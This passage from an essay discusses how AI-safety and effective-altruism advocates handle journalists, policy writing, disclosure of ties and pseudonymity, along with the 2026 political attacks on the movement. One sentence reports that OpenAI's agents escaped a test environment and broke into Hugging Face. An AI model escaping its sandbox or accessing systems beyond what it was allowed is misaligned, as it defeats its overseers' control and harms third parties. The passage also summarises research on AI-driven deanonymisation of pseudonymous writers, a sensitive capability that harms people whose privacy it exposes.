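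Silence also sends reporters to detractors, as a commenter had warned in 2022. *Why Talk to Journalists* lists the likely ones as AI companies' press officers, enthusiasts for faster AI development and political opponents of the safety movement. The journalist thought misquotation was rarer than people fear, and argued that even a misquoted source may improve an article. The journalist offered no figures for this, and reporters have an obvious interest in people talking to them. The journalist's example is more persuasive. In a CNN story about a suicide involving ChatGPT, an anonymous former OpenAI employee described the race between AI companies, which connected a single death to a wider safety problem.

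### What a writer can keep private

Advocates of caution can accept much of this and reply that it applies to disclosing beliefs, not contacts. A person can publicly support a halt to AI development and explain that they are backing a weaker bill because it might pass, without saying which offices they visited. That would satisfy most of what Leahy and Gabe demand without leaving any aide with something to explain.

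The best response from advocates of openness is that caution seldom stops at protecting names. A writer who starts by leaving out a staffer's name may go on to soften how they describe the policy, and then the fear behind it, each time for a plausible reason. Caution on the forums also offers limited protection, since Bordelon wrote his Politico series without quoting them.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, had suggested a way to tell these cases apart. In *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, Salamon (2021) described guarding one's honour as picking a standard, such as always paying debts, and trying to be known for keeping it. Managing PR, in her account, means trying to predict which words will upset people, especially the media, and avoiding those words. This has no natural end, and Salamon thought it makes people fear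 imagined threats and tends to stop them communicating at all. In a comment on the EA Forum, she said she wanted a community that attends to the parts of its reputation it cares about and does not worry about PR as such.

Akash reviewed Salamon's essay in January 2023, a few months before his trip. He had gone back to it at least twice, but wanted examples from her own life and more advice on how to apply it. Another reviewer agreed that keeping a standard and avoiding upset are different tasks, and that only the first has limits, but was not convinced that "honour" and "PR" were the best names for them. The reviewer also suspected that the fear of shadows affects many people but not everyone.

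For policy writing, her distinction works better than either reviewer's doubts might suggest. "We don't publish what staffers tell us in private unless they agree" is a fixed standard. A writer can state it in the post and keep it even when naming someone would make a better story. Leaving out one's fear of extinction because a reader might find it odd is PR in her sense. Her advice helps less with vocabulary. Mukobi broke no standard of honour when he called professors "unaligned", and he could have noticed the problem only by imagining a professor reading it. A writer does have to think about strangers to be understood by them, but that is a much smaller job than making sure none of them is annoyed.

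### Checking and rewriting a draft

The cases so far suggest some checks for a post about strategy:

- Read each sentence about tactics on its own, with the author's name under it. If it states a view that the author rejects, put the rejection in the same sentence.
- Replace words that mean something different outside the forum, such as "aligned", "allied" or "our people".
- Give the reason for a plan beside the plan, and repeat it in any linked document that people may share separately.
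- Ask anyone whom a colleague could recognise, even if the post does not name them. A party, a committee and a month may be enough to identify an aide.
- If something has to stay private, say so. The journalist who wrote *How to Talk to Journalists* advises that openly declining to discuss a topic works better than trying to dodge it, and the same should hold in a post.
- Imagine the official in question reading the passage. If the author would be ashamed of the plan and not just the phrasing, editing will not help.

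The following illustration is invented. Suppose an advocate writes in a quick take:

> We should work the friendly committee staffers first and lead with cyber, not x-risk.

"X-risk" is forum shorthand for existential risk. A news story might use the sentence like this:

> In a post on a website popular with effective altruists, one advocate proposed to "work the friendly committee staffers" and "lead with cyber, not x-risk."

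The quotations are accurate, and most readers would conclude that the advocate means to manipulate congressional aides and conceal the real agenda. Suppose, however, that the advocate had something more ordinary in mind. The group wants to start with staff who already know about AI, because they can spot faults in its proposal. Its memo opens with cyberattacks, which the committee already handles, and discusses extinction further down the same page. The advocate could have written:

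> We'll first ask to meet committee staff who already work on AI, because they can quickly tell us what is wrong with our proposal. We open our memo with cyberattacks, which the committee already deals with, and then explain our biggest worry, that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

This version is longer and duller, but it describes the same plan and names nobody. If only two people on the committee work on AI, the advocate should ask them first or not mention the committee. A reporter can still quote the line about extinction, and critics can still object to the lobbying, but they will be objecting to what the group intends to do.

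If the advocate meant to keep extinction out of the meetings, the new version would be false, and worse than the original because it would deceive the forum's readers as well as the staffers. An accurate rewrite would have to say that the group will not mention its main concern at the first meeting. An advocate who was unwilling to see that in a newspaper should bring up extinction at the meeting.

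## Forum accounts and old posts as evidence of ties, 2025 and 2026

Rewriting a quick take changes what a reporter can quote from it, but the account that posted it stays public under the same name. In October 2026 a student newspaper cited the age of one such account to argue that effective altruists had coordinated a campaign. A similar investigation in Washington a year earlier had not visibly drawn on the forums.

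The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from November 2025, covers the Horizon fellowship that Bordelon had written about two years before. The Examiner used grants, job histories and Horizon's profiles of its fellows, and cited no posts from either forum. It counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported $11.8 million that Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave in 2023, on top of the seed grant Bordelon had reported.

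The Examiner's new argument concerned export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Two of the fellows' profiles mention work on these controls. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no answer, so there is no evidence of what the fellow did there. The Examiner acknowledged that national-security hawks also want export controls, so Banks may not have needed persuading.

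The article mentions public writing once, in Horizon's favour. The Examiner noted that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing overly burdensome regulation. If a fellow is suspected of belonging to a bloc, a signed essay disagreeing with that bloc is better evidence against the suspicion than any statement from Horizon's press office.

### The attacks of September 2026

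By then the White House already treated EA as a political opponent. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, had described the EA and AI safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left that was angry about losing influence. He accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws" for the whole country.

The quarrel grew much louder after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage that gives large models most of their abilities. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly.

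Trump officials responded by attacking the movement by name. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) collected examples for Fortune in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the movement's ideology dangerous. Nolan and Forlini thought opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit wider worries about AI before they led to legislation. They also cited a 2024 survey on the EA Forum, which was ordinary research the movement had published about itself. They reported from it that about 70% of members lean left and 75% are white, figures that better phrasing would not have changed, and they called EA "a textbook political target" for Trump.

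Other writers looked into people's pasts. Crozier (2026) reported in the Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Four days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR, which tests AI models, partly because its chief executive had advocated open borders. The foundation also brought up a 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board by Aviv Ovadya, who later advised OpenAI on a grant programme. The submission outlined options for Donald Trump's account, such as delaying his posts by seven days, which the foundation called a model of political censorship. The submission is fair evidence of Ovadya's views on moderating Facebook in 2021, but the chief executive's opinion on borders has no bearing on whether METR tests models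 well.

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) criticized the whole rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong. He argued that its history of abusive experiments and "race science" matters now that its alumni are asking the public to trust them on AI. Not all the critics disliked regulation. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that EA had grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead.

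### The Stanford Review on an open letter

The clearest use of a forum account is in Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, published on 29 October. The Review alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It said they exploited an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, Coxon's resignation, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

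OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, two congressmen who had taken donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills, one of which was an amended version of an existing proposal. The letter followed on 28 July. The Review counted 1,300 signatories and described the letter as a call to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) had counted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. It described a milder request, that the US government help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. The Review's description overstates what the employees asked for, because a government can build such tools without deciding to use them.

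Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organisational support. The Review found this in a public statement, which it quoted. It then linked Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to EA.

Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015, and the Forum hosts a post of a talk from a 2016 EA conference in San Francisco. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and he advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The Review also pointed out that the institute has a Forum account.

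These facts show that Hedley has known the movement for more than ten years, has worked for organisations close to it and probably shares some of its views. They are relevant to how much weight a reader gives the letter. The Forum account adds little, since anyone can open one, as a journalist did in 2022 to explain how reporters use the Forum. The Review mentioned that Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but Hedley joined Longview in 2024, two years after FTX collapsed.

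The evidence on Adler is thinner. The Review wrote that he had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, founded by "fellow effective altruist Jason Crawford". It linked to sources for its claims about Hedley's career and Adler's donations, but not for this one. Crawford is best known for promoting progress studies, a separate movement concerned with how technology and economic growth improve people's lives. Neither founding an institute for that nor working there would make someone an effective altruist. Adler is better known as a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which is a more obvious reason for him to help employees of AI companies write to the government.

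The Review also found that Adler donated to a political action committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. He and Anthropic evidently wanted some of the same things from Congress, but a donation record can't show whether either asked the other for anything.

Somebody obviously coordinated a letter with more than a thousand signatures, and the named nonprofits are the likely candidates. The Review's larger claim is that a network planned to use the letter, the break-in and a resignation six weeks later to gain influence. To support that, it would need something like a draft with a timetable, messages between the organisers and Coxon, or an account from somebody who was there. Bordelon had an email and a recording when he wrote about RAND, but the Review cited nothing of that kind about Hedley or Adler.

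Shared signatures are poor evidence of a shared plan. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a declaration of November 2026, calls Anthropic's attempt to amass power "reckless". Its signers include Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and well known on LessWrong, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster and became known online for mocking people like Soares. The statement is also evidence against the idea of a single bloc working for Anthropic, because some of the company's harshest critics come from AI safety.

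### Coxon's past and the industry's part

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long disagreed with EA about the risks of AI, applied similar reasoning to Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that a "long-time AGI doomer" had joined AI companies and later gone public, with his network's help, at a time he chose. Goertzel relied on Coxon's affiliations rather than any forum posts. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, according to another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel also cited 80,000 Hours, which for years advised talented young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

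If the scholarship is real, it weakens the story that a programmer with no prior views became frightened by his own work, because Coxon seems to have worried about AI before he built it. But people often enter a field because they are worried about it, and general careers advice isn't an instruction to one reader. Goertzel's main evidence that the resignation was part of an orchestrated strategy was its timing. He also thought Coxon's fears were sincere, and reported that Coxon left two months before his shares vested, a financial sacrifice that makes a publicity motive less likely.

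In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) examined the critics' own ties. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from September and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each became much more common right after Coxon's resignation, which had reached 173 million views. Much of the promotion came from accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and pro-industry advocacy groups such as Leading the Future. Johnston conceded that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny, and that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to industry.

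Johnston's figures are good evidence that people with a financial interest are spreading these attacks. They are weaker evidence of coordination, for the same reason that the Review's are. Critics who read the same viral resignation would have started tweeting at the same time without anybody organising them, and Johnston found the accounts by searching for people who were already promoting the argument. Anyone who thinks Hedley's old account proves little should be equally careful with a map of who retweets whom. Hedley joined the Forum in 2015, and that would remain true even if industry money paid for all the tweets.

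### Disclosing ties

The tests for wording a draft protect an author against selective quotation. They would not have helped Hedley, because the Review cited the existence of his account without quoting any of its posts. Authors in his position can still decide how openly to describe the connection.

An old record does the most harm when it contradicts what its owner says now. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, March 2025) responded to a *Wired* article in which Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term a bit outdated. *Wired* noted that her husband had co-founded one of the movement's best-known philanthropic organisations. burner2 added that her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the giving pledge run by the EA group Giving What We Can. A commenter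 then cited Daniela and her husband's 2017 wedding page, which said they were both excited about effective altruism.

burner2 did not ask Amodei to call herself an effective altruist. It would have been enough, in burner2's view, to acknowledge that EA's principles motivate many people at Anthropic. Another user, Mjreard, extended the advice to people who have left the movement: they should admit that they once belonged and, ideally, explain what changed. Mjreard also thought hardly anybody cared about EA except its members and critics acting in bad faith. Neel Nanda disagreed, because many people working on AI in Silicon Valley had a low opinion of it. The Pentagon's posts suggest that Nanda was right, and they make Mjreard's advice more useful, since a hostile reader is now more likely to check.

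Disclosure has drawbacks. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist found the *Wired* quotations misleading, but sympathised with anyone whose public statements a journalist is combing for the worst line. Ben West, another commenter, considered it a low blow to use a wedding page, and said that several people he wanted to hire for leadership jobs in EA had refused partly because they didn't want the Forum discussing their private lives. A user named Jason replied that once outsiders know that EA's supporters hold large stakes in Anthropic, they will reasonably expect the movement to show that its policy proposals are free of that interest, which is hard to do in a technical field. An author who discloses a tie can't fairly be accused of hiding it, but may still have to show that it didn't influence the proposal.

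Individuals also can't disclose ties that their institutions leave vague. A grantee may not know the answer when a reporter asks whether they work for "an EA organisation". In a March 2025 post on *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a running page of short posts, Gooen (2020) asked for public clarification of how EA and Open Philanthropy were related. It seemed to him that the foundation paid for most of the movement's activity and tried not to take responsibility for it.

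Two or three sentences of disclosure would usually be enough for a post about policy. The author can name past jobs and grants that readers might think relevant, say whether they still consider themselves part of the movement, and list who asked for the post or saw it in draft. The last item is the most valuable because it addresses whether someone else directed the post, which critics tend to infer from the other items. Disclosure won't prevent a story. *Pacing the Frontier* had openly named supporters and the Review still wrote an exposé, but readers of the exposé can see that nobody had hidden who helped.

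### Pseudonyms and deletion

People in Washington used to advise colleagues to blog under a pseudonym if at all, but a pseudonym now gives much less protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real names, removed the identifying details and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%). When it offered a name, it was right about 90% of the time, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide, so a careful pseudonymous writer would be harder to find. But pseudonyms used to protect writers mostly because identifying them took so much work, and the agent did in minutes what might take a human investigator hours.

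In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues showed in *Frontier models need only one text* that a model may not need to search to identify a writer. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single texts and asked who had written them. It identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine-learning conference, and the username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. It did best with people whose other writing had been in its training data. Neither team tested the EA Forum or LessWrong, but someone with years of signed posts there who opens a second account to write more frankly about Congress is the sort of writer at risk. If a careless reporter printed a wrong guess, it could also hurt someone who had nothing to do with the post.

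Deleting a post works no better, because copies can remain online. Sempere's copy of the Forum includes burner2's post, the replies to it, and Gooen's quick take. The EA Forum's *Journalism* page, which gathers posts on that subject, also appears on a second version of the site headed "EA Forum Bot Site". The Review linked to a cached copy of the Future Fund's website for the FTX grant to Longview.

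Removing a record can make the reporting worse. Goertzel noted that the lists of who had received Good Ventures scholarships no longer seemed to be public. He still printed the $20,159 from the second-hand reading, and called the exact figure "online gossip". If the list had still been online, he or his readers could have checked the figure. An author who regrets an old post is usually better off leaving it up with a dated note at the top about what they now think. Tiku did not mention the note that Mukobi had added to his post, but anyone who looks up the original will see the note first.
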